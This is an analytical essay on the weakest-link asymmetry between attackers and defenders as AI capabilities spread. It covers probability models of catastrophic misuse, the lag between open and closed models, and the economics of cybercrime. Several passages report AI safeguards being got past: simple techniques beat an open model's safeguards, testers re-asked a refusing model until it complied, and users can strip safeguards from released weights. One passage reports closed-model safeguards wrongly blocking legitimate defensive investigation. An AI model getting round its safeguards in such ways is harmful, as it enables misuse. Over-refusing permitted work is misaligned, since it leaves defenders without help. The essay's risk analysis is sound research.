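# The Weakest-Link Asymmetry Between Attackers and Defenders as AI Capabilities Spread

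## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The weakest-link asymmetry is the idea that a defender must succeed everywhere and every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The idea is older than computers, and people have applied it to city walls, airports and terrorist campaigns. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to argue that powerful AI systems will help attackers more than defenders as the systems become cheap and common. They worry most about attacks that could each kill millions of people.

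Suppose a hundred companies make DNA to order, and ninety-nine of them check each order against a list of dangerous viruses and refuse the suspicious ones. Someone who wants the genes of such a virus can still buy them from the hundredth. Now suppose that only a few hundred people know what to order and how to use it, and that an AI system begins to give competent help to anyone who asks. The gap left by the hundredth company becomes much more dangerous, because far more people can use it and one of them may want to.

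Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability spreads. What a few states or well-funded laboratories can do today, many people will be able to do later, through falling prices, open release, theft or imitation. This spread is called diffusion.
2. Some of those who gain the capability want to do great harm. The people or groups with both the ability and the will to attempt a given attack make up the attacker pool.
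3. One success is enough, because the attack is catastrophic: its harm is so large or irreversible that society cannot treat it as a loss to absorb and learn from.
4. Defense must therefore be complete. Defenders have to protect the whole attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could strike a system, a population or a territory.
5. Defenders cannot reach that coverage (the share of the attack surface that they protect effectively) before the capability reaches the attacker pool.

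If all five hold, a catastrophic attack becomes likely unless somebody slows the diffusion or stops the attackers in advance.

The fourth premise is a stronger claim than it looks. Ninety-nine percent coverage stops most attackers who strike at random, and fails only against those who can find the gap or who try often enough that a small chance of success per attempt adds up. The fifth premise depends on timing. A defense that will be complete in ten years doesn't help against a capability that spreads in two, but the danger in that case is temporary. The first premise applies to defenders as well, since they also gain the new capability, so the conclusion follows only if equal gains on both sides do not cancel out.

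### Three asymmetries under one name

People who say that "the attacker only needs to succeed once" often have three separate things in mind.

The asymmetry of many targets is that a single attacker can concentrate on one point of the attack surface while the defender spreads money and attention over all of it. This supports the premise that defense must be complete. It holds even if there is only one attacker, but it depends on there being many points to attack and on the attacker being able to find the weak one.

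Many attackers are a problem for a defender because they make many attempts. If a thousand burglars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a bank vault, at least one will probably get in, even if the vault has no weak side and is the only one the defender has to protect. This asymmetry is why diffusion matters. It also supports the premise that some people who gain the capability will want to do harm, since a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

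Irreversible harm is a separate condition, and only it supports the premise that one successful attack is enough. Credit-card fraud has an enormous number of targets and attackers, and fraudsters succeed every day, but banks refund the customer, study the trick and adjust. An essay from The Course Correct, a series on catastrophic risk, describes this as the normal way to make a technology safer, in which people deploy early versions, watch what happens and improve the next one. This process breaks down when the first failure is a pandemic, because the harm cannot be undone.

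So evidence for one asymmetry is not evidence for the others. For example, a count of unpatched computers helps estimate the number of targets, but not how many people want to cause a disaster.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the asymmetry came from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying for their party conference. Thatcher survived, and the next morning the IRA claimed the attack and added a threat: "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always." The Irish news site TheJournal.ie and Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, both give this wording. Looser versions appear in academic work. The threat involves one attacker,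 one principal target and many tries over the years, so it is closer to the example of the thousand burglars than to that of the hundred DNA companies.

One of the looser versions of the argument appears in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, an economic model of terrorism by Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009). They cite the congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which also observed that terrorists need to succeed only once. They give two reasons why a government might be in this position. The first is that some targets are physically linked. The bomb that brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that an airline in Malta had screened first, so one careless airline exposed the others. The second is political, because voters judge a government by whether any attack gets through. Arce and colleagues cite evidence that even one terrorist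 event makes a change of cabinet more likely.

The political reason lends little support to the argument about AI. A bomb in one railway station leaves the others standing. One success is enough for the attacker because of how the public judges it, whereas the catastrophic version of the argument requires the physical damage itself to be unbearable.

The term "weakest link" comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 was writing about cooperation among neighbors. He asked how much of a public good (something that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it) people will provide voluntarily, and he showed that the answer depends on how individual efforts combine. In his illustration, people build dikes around a circular island, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If the builders' efforts are x₁ to xₙ, then:

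- under the ordinary rule, the community gets the sum of the efforts;
- under the weakest-link rule, it gets the minimum, min(x₁, …, xₙ);
- under the best-shot rule, it gets the maximum, max(x₁, …, xₙ), as when any one person's effort might secure a prize that matters to everybody.

Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal amount of protection under a weakest-link rule than under the ordinary rule. When the lowest dike determines everyone's protection, nobody can shelter behind a neighbor's higher one. Shirking is a bigger problem for best-shot goods.

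The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security, where programmers and system administrators together keep a system running. If people differ in how burdensome they find effort, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because the person who finds effort most burdensome sets the level for all, and a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually careless. If everyone is identical, the size of the group makes no difference to a weakest-link system. Under the ordinary rule, reliability rises with the number of people. Varian's result also applies to the DNA companies, so a hundred firms under one enforced standard are safer than ten that each decide for themselves.

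Security practitioners call this predicament the "defender's dilemma". Varian does not use the phrase, which is a common saying in the field more than a theorem. The closest formal match is probably the model in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016), which combines both of Hirshleifer's rules in one conflict. The defending group is as strong as its weakest member, and the attacking group is as strong as its best member.

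### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that civilization is at stake, which none of the writers above claimed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, because we cannot uninvent a technology.

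Bostrom's main example is an altered history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough instead. Governments could have tried to ban the physics or confiscate the glass, but he thinks many cities would have been destroyed anyway.

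Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. And human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

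Two of Bostrom's cases show how the number of attackers trades off against the harm each can do. In one, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In the other, the same five people working for a year produce a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years in this case, because it takes only one group. The premise that one success is enough holds in the biological case but not the nuclear one. Devastation with easy nuclear weapons would require hundreds of people to each destroy a city, and a defense that stopped most of them would save most cities.

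Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias. Many people in technology believe that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the spread of destructive power as an established fact. It is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a single unlucky discovery, because a long calm record before that discovery would look much the same whether or not his hypothesis is true.

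### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war have long asked whether attackers or defenders have the easier task. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, said that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann made this measurable in 1998 by defining the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender needs to hold it. Outside land warfare, the balance becomes the relative cost of attacking and defending for a stated objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

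Each of those qualifications matters, as The Course Correct shows with invented countries whose technology stays the same throughout. Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, and taking it would cost three times what Nationplace must spend to prevent it, a balance of 3:1 in favor of defense. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the defenders have to spread themselves over the whole country and the balance may fall to 1:1. An attack by Countryland on the exposed coast of Stateground might cost half as much as the defense, a balance of 1:2. Knowing the balance in only one direction is not enough. If Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of the cost of defending it, both countries would have some reason to strike first, even with Nationplace's mountains.

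A defense against one enemy can also make another more dangerous. In the same example, Stateground has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. The walls protect it from invasion, but they also keep the disease from coming back, so Stateground no longer has that reason not to use the weapon.

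"AI favors offense" is not yet a testable claim. The weakest-link asymmetry does not settle which side has the advantage even in a single conflict. In a made-up example, a defender must protect 1,000 sites, and spending $10,000 on each keeps out any attacker who spends less than $20 million. The defender has to succeed everywhere and the attacker only once, but defending every site costs $10 million, while breaking into one costs at least $20 million. A structural disadvantage can therefore be affordable. The ratio between the two sides' costs may also change as both spend more. Researchers use the term OD-scaling (offensive-then-defensive scaling) for the pattern in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

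### The argument applied to AI

People who apply the argument to AI mostly have biological weapons and cyberattacks in mind. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" in an essay that The Course Correct quotes, though he thinks later technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. The argument gives AI companies a reason to restrict what their systems will do for the public, and governments a reason to care about who can obtain the most capable systems.

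There is some evidence of that caution in practice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than a hundred experts, counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results are a reason for care, but they fall well short of showing that the models would provide such help. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since the companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools. But this is only evidence that attackers have the tools, and defenders have them too.

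People who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black-ball inventions would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance, up to real-time surveillance of the whole world. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to avoid that outcome. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology, he proposes an alternative called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He argues that developers should speed up technologies that make the world safer and more resilient, and slow or restrict those likely to centralize power or pose uncontrolled risks. His examples of technologies to speed up include resilient infrastructure, tools for responding to pandemics, and encryption, according to the cryptocurrency news site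 BeInCrypto.

Buterin grants that offense can dominate in a given field, but he has argued that strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another. Cannons ended the usefulness of castles, for example, yet it is not clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This reply is weak for catastrophes, because excellent cybersecurity does not make up for a pandemic. His program is more persuasive as a direct attack on the fifth premise, that defenders cannot reach the necessary coverage in time, because he aims to have the vaccines and secure software in place before the dangerous capability spreads.

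The Course Correct supports careful work of this kind but objects to what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of inventing defensive technology faster. The objection is strongest for rival states, where either side may strike first and one side's defenses can alarm the other. It is much weaker for the lone bioterrorist, the case the weakest-link argument is mostly about, because the roles of attacker and defender are fixed.

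In Hirshleifer's terms, safety is sometimes a sum. For example, more AI systems searching for software flaws will find more flaws. Where safety depends on the lowest dike, extra effort helps only if it reaches that dike. A more relaxed view treats safety as a sum and holds that none of this special effort is necessary. Most people do not want to cause disasters, so on this view AI systems working for decent people will greatly outnumber those working for attackers and will win. But a million well-behaved AI systems do nothing about the hundredth DNA company unless some of them help to find it or to treat the people its customer infects.

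## How a rare success becomes likely as more people gain the capability

The chance that at least one of the thousand burglars gets into the bank vault is about 63 percent. Each burglar fails with probability 0.999, so the probability that all of them fail is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 0.37. In every other case, at least one succeeds.

The same calculation works for any dangerous capability. Suppose that N people have it, that a share m of them attempt an attack in a given year, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. There are then mN attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^(mN). So:

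chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^(mN)

N grows as the capability spreads. The share m is small because few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and fewer still act on the wish. The probability p depends on the attackers' skill and on the defenses they meet. Nobody has measured these quantities for catastrophic attacks, so the numbers below are illustrative and based on the assumption that 1 in 10,000 people with the capability tries each year.

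| People with the capability (N) | Attempts per year (mN) | Yearly risk if p = 0.1 | Yearly risk if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |

In the column for p = 0.1, the risk rises from the top row to the bottom only because there are more people, not because anyone becomes more skilled or malicious. Cutting p to 0.001, for example by adding layers of defense, lowers the yearly risk with a million people from near certainty to about 10 percent, which still adds up to about 63 percent over a decade.

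When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on p × m × N, the expected number of successes per year. While this product is well below 1, the risk is roughly equal to it. When the product reaches 0.7, the risk is about 50%. To keep the risk constant while N grows tenfold, defenders must cut p or m tenfold.

History offers only a loose check on these numbers. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), an account of a Swiss project with life scientists, reports participants' remark that there had been only one large case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001, although many of the tools had been available for years. If 30,000 people could have done something similar throughout the 17 years from 2001 to 2018, that one success would imply about two successes a year once a million people had the capability. But a single event is compatible with a very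 wide range of rates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly risk with a million capable people runs from about 5 percent to near certainty. The letters also killed five people, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk of attacks that could kill millions.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Attackers often face the same obstacles, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose they all rely on one published pathogen recipe that is equally likely to be useless (p = 0 for everyone) or sound (p = 0.2 for everyone). The average p is 0.1, as in the table. With one attempt, the risk is 10 percent, as the formula predicts. With a hundred, the formula gives near certainty, but the true risk is just under 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the recipe is useless and nobody can succeed.

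If all attackers have the same chance of success, p, but its value is uncertain, using the average p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n overstates the risk that at least one of n attackers succeeds. Differences in p between attackers do not cause this overstatement. If five of ten attackers have a 20 percent chance and the other five have none, the risk is 67 percent, slightly more than the 65 percent for ten attackers with a 10 percent chance each.

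Past failures are also more informative when attempts are correlated. After ten failures with the doubtful recipe, the probability that it is useless rises from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If everybody knew that p was 0.1 and that attempts were independent, the eleventh attempt would still have a 0.1 chance of success after ten failures.

This reassurance lasts only while the obstacle remains. If someone corrects the recipe, p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises from 0 to 0.2 for everybody at once, and with a hundred attempts a year, at least one success within the year is almost certain. AI could make such jumps more common, because attackers who ask the same model for help will tend to receive the same mistakes and will all benefit when a better version appears. A long run of failures before that release would then be a poor guide to the year after it.

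### Newcomers are different

The formula also gives everyone with the capability the same chance of success, but the first people to gain it are usually trained specialists, and those who come later tend to have less skill. If the first 1,000 people succeed in 10 percent of their attempts and the other 999,000 in 0.1 percent, the yearly risk with a million people is about 10 percent, rather than the near certainty in the table. Even so, the newcomers account for about nine-tenths of the expected successes, because there are so many of them.

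Predictions about amateur biology have often left out this step. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls it a "myth" that the do-it-yourself biology community could offer bioterrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It quotes a 2008 forecast of a world in which almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. Such forecasts may be right that equipment will spread, but they are mistaken if they depend on everyone who owns it using it as well as a specialist does.

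AI weakens this objection because it can spread expertise as well as equipment. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, developers could not rule out that AI would meaningfully help novices. If such help raised the newcomers' success rate in the example above from 0.1 to 1 percent, the yearly risk would rise from about 10 percent to 64 percent, even if the number of people stayed the same.

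It is harder to say how m, the share of capable people who would attempt an attack, changes as the capability spreads. It could rise, because trained biologists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something, while someone who seeks out a dangerous skill from scratch may intend to use it. But most people who gain a capability by downloading an AI model never went looking for it, so the share of them who would attempt an attack may be tiny.

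Diffusion can also lower p, since defenders gain the capability too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that openly released models "broaden defensive capability" and let people find and repair vulnerabilities. It also reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open models for part of the investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged their work as an attack.

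Although the companies have a commercial interest in open models, their argument is sound but incomplete. Repairing a software flaw can reduce p to zero for everyone who uses the software. But if N grows a thousandfold and m stays the same, p must fall to a thousandth of its earlier value to keep the risk from rising. The Course Correct is right that the balance varies with the attacker and the objective, so p may fall that far for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another.

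### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson studied how skill and numbers trade off in biological risk. They asked whether a biological disaster was more likely to come from one of the many people with few resources or from one of the few powerful actors. The paper's full title names biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments as the candidates.

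In Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model, an actor must complete every step in a series that runs from intending harm to releasing a pathogen. They assume that power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. They also assume that the chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one for strong actors.

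Researchers found that if a disaster happens, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed to cause the disaster falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100,000 amateurs who complete any given step 10 percent of the time, 1,000 professionals who complete it 50 percent of the time, and 10 state programs that complete it 95 percent of the time. If everyone tries once, the expected numbers of successes are:

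| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Professionals | State programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 125 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1 | 6 |

Each extra step cuts the amateurs' successes by a factor of ten but the states' by only 5 percent, so the amateurs' enormous advantage in numbers disappears after a few steps. Anything that completes a step for the attacker moves the situation up the table. A company that sells finished DNA completes the step of making it, and an AI system could complete the planning.

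Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose an amateur has a 90 percent chance of completing each of two steps and a 1 percent chance of completing the third, for an overall chance of 0.8 percent. Perfect help with the two easy steps raises the overall chance only to 1 percent, while help that raises the hard step to 50 percent raises it to about 40 percent. A test of how much AI helps people with biology in general can therefore overstate how much it raises their chance of success if the help does not reach the hardest step.

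The model uses assumed curves, not data about real attacks, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the point at which amateurs become the main threat. It also assumes an actor who already intends to cause a disaster. A government may be far less willing than a lone extremist, and a user of the model has to account for that difference separately. With the invented numbers, if states were a thousand times less willing than everyone else, professionals would be the main threat for a chain of ten steps. The anthrax letters fit this picture, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory had sent them, but they are only one case.

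### Why average harm misleads

Sandberg and Nelson's model concerns who is most likely to cause an event, which can differ from who is likely to cause the most harm. The difference is large when harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare, but far less rare than under a bell curve.

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 attacks kill 10 people and the remaining one kills 10 million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, though no single attack kills close to that number. Someone who studied 100 past attacks would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no large one, and would then estimate the average at 10 deaths, about a thousand times too low. Preventing all 999 ordinary attacks would reduce the average by less than 10 deaths.

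The same thing happens with smoother distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed curve, the chance that harm exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If every attack kills at least one person and α is 1.1, the typical (median) attack kills about two people and the mean is 11 deaths. The worst 1 percent of attacks cause about two-thirds of all deaths. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a real sample tends to keep rising as new records arrive. Population size limits the deaths from any real attack, but that limit is far too high to make the average stable.

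In the formula for repeated attempts, N and p have to refer to a stated level of harm. Far more people could poison a salad bar than could start a pandemic, and p is much lower for the pandemic. A high success rate in small attacks is therefore not evidence of a high success rate in catastrophic ones. Many failed small attacks are equally weak evidence that catastrophe is impossible, particularly if the people who could cause one have hardly ever tried.

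### How quickly N grows

Researchers can directly measure part of the spread of AI capabilities by tracking the delay between the best closed models and equally capable open-weight ones. This delay is a rough measure of how long a frontier capability stays under its developer's control. The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can download, modify and run the model in private.

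Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, using an index that combines many tests. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. This test favors open models, because one counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of resampled datasets. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

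Later figures from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) are similar, though they use a different index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared.

These estimates are probably too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private testing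 run them less well.

General ability is also only a stand-in for dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking skills directly. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

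Other tests in 2026 still put the lag in hacking at around half a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, were more alarmed. They found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, five months after Anthropic, where they work, announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the finding does not mean that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. A joint British and American test, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found that another leading open model was still well behind.

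Fasano and colleagues' findings on safeguards matter more for N. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Millions of people can use a closed model, but for a dangerous task N includes only those who can get around its safeguards. With an open release, N can include nearly everyone who can run the model. AISI adds that the release is irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

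Lower costs let more people attempt attacks and let each person make more attempts. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could therefore afford about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with the closed models. These retries are correlated, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, but they do overcome obstacles that depend on chance. For example, when DeepSeek's model refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within about a year.

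In the table's terms, a capability could go from 1,000 vetted users to a million people on the day someone publishes the weights. At p = 0.1 the yearly risk would jump from 1 percent to near certainty, and at p = 0.001 from 0.01 percent to about 10 percent. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Whether four months or seven is enough depends on what they have to do. Software companies can repair many flaws in a few months, but a finished repair may not reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing.

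None of these measurements gives a lag for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. A downloaded model can give advice about a pathogen, but the user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to follow that advice. N may therefore grow more slowly for biological attacks than the number of downloads suggests. Defenders in biology also need more time, since a few months are rarely enough to develop a vaccine and produce it for everyone.

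## Why most weak targets are never attacked

The chance that some attack succeeds depends on the number of attempts, and most weak targets are never attacked. Reservoirs, crowded markets and badly maintained computers go unharmed year after year, though many would be easy to damage. If defenders had to succeed everywhere and every time, far more of them would have failed by now.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that about a fifth of internet users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet a fifth of users were not losing their accounts. The usual model of computer security, in which one attacker tries everything against one defender, cannot explain this because there are too few attackers to do that to every user. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that even if two million people worked as cybercriminals, about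 a third as many as write software for a living, two billion internet users would still outnumber them a thousand to one.

Criminals who want money therefore tend to work on a crowd. They try the same trick on a very large number of accounts and keep whatever comes in. In Florêncio and Herley's model, slightly simplified, the attack is profitable only if:

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C

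Here p₁ is the chance that the first user falls for the trick, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and so on for all N users. C is the cost of reaching them all, and s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft.

In Hirshleifer's terms, this attacker faces the sum of users' efforts rather than the weakest link. Every careful user lowers the expected takings, and if the takings fall below the attack's cost, C, the criminals give up and the careless users escape too. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

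The weakest link matters again when an attacker wants one particular target, because that attacker picks whichever method has the best chance of success for its cost. The target therefore cannot neglect any defense. Banks and heads of state face attackers like this, but most people do not.

### Why criminals miss most of the people they could rob

In a second paper, Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of victims as a problem of diagnosis. Some people are "viable" targets, meaning that an attack on them would make a profit, but the attacker cannot see who they are. An attack on a viable target brings a net gain G, and an attack on anyone else wastes its cost C. If a share d of the population is viable, attacking everyone pays only when:

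d > C / (G + C)

If 1 person in 100 is viable, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

Attackers who cannot afford to attack everyone have to guess who is vulnerable from clues such as a person's address or job. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker's guesses rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable plan reaches 82 percent of viable targets when 1 person in 10 is viable, but only 34 percent when 1 in 100 is. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, because most of the remaining targets are too hard to tell apart from everyone else to be worth attacking.

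A weakness that few people share is hard to exploit. Herley constructs a case in which everyone has one of 10,000 different weaknesses, and each weakness affects only 1 person in 10,000. The most profitable strategy is then to attack fewer than 1 percent of the population.

Attackers can also fail through bad luck. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and 1 in 1,000 succeeds. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that the attacker has found no victim and lost $20,000, with no good way to tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Learning to recognize viable targets would help, but that takes many examples of them, which the attacker lacks.

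Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains the scammers' choice of story in the same way. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but the long correspondence with each person who replies takes a lot of time. A story about a Nigerian fortune drives away skeptical people before they waste the scammer's time.

A thief who breaks into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

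### What changes when attacks become cheap

The same formulas show how fragile this protection is. The table uses Herley's model with the same 90 percent ability to rank targets. It assumes a population of 200 million containing 2,000 viable targets, each worth $2,000 to the attacker. The dollar amounts are invented, and only the cost of an attempt changes from row to row.

| Cost per person attacked | People attacked under the most profitable plan | Victims | Profit |
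|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | about 240 | about 4 | about $3,000 |
| $2 | about 57,000 | about 100 | about $90,000 |
| $0.20 | about 3 million | about 700 | about $840,000 |

When each attempt costs $20, nearly all the viable targets are safe because attackers can't afford to look for them. When an attempt costs 20 cents, more than a third become victims, even though they are no more careless and the attacker is no better at recognizing them.

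Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will lower the cost of attacks. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left rarely used software alone. If a model can find simple flaws cheaply, small programs become worth attacking. Attackers can also tolerate some errors. If one in ten attempts fails because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

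Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call companies that lag in security "trailing-edge organizations". These firms run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and are slow to install updates. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

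Murphy and Stone start from the claim that there have been many more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them. One piece of evidence is that the ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required a lot of training, which suggests it could have attacked more victims with more staff. Many firms could therefore rely on what Murphy and Stone call "security by obscurity". Spending little on defense was fairly reasonable for these firms, and many spent more only after an attack.

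AI removes the shortage of labor. An attacker can leave much of the work to a model, people without technical training can attempt attacks, and those responsible become harder to trace and punish. AI also shortens the time firms have to react. One researcher used a 2024 model, along with public descriptions of several serious flaws and the code's change history, to build working attacks within hours.

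Finally, Murphy and Stone argue that AI's help to defenders will reach these firms late. AI can write repairs faster, but writing them rarely caused the delay. Google's security researchers report that about 97 percent of the flaws they find are fixed before the deadline for publishing them. The delay comes when companies have to install the repairs. In March 2017, the credit bureau Equifax was warned about a flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stayed for 76 days, taking the records of about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its updates and keep a proper inventory of its systems.

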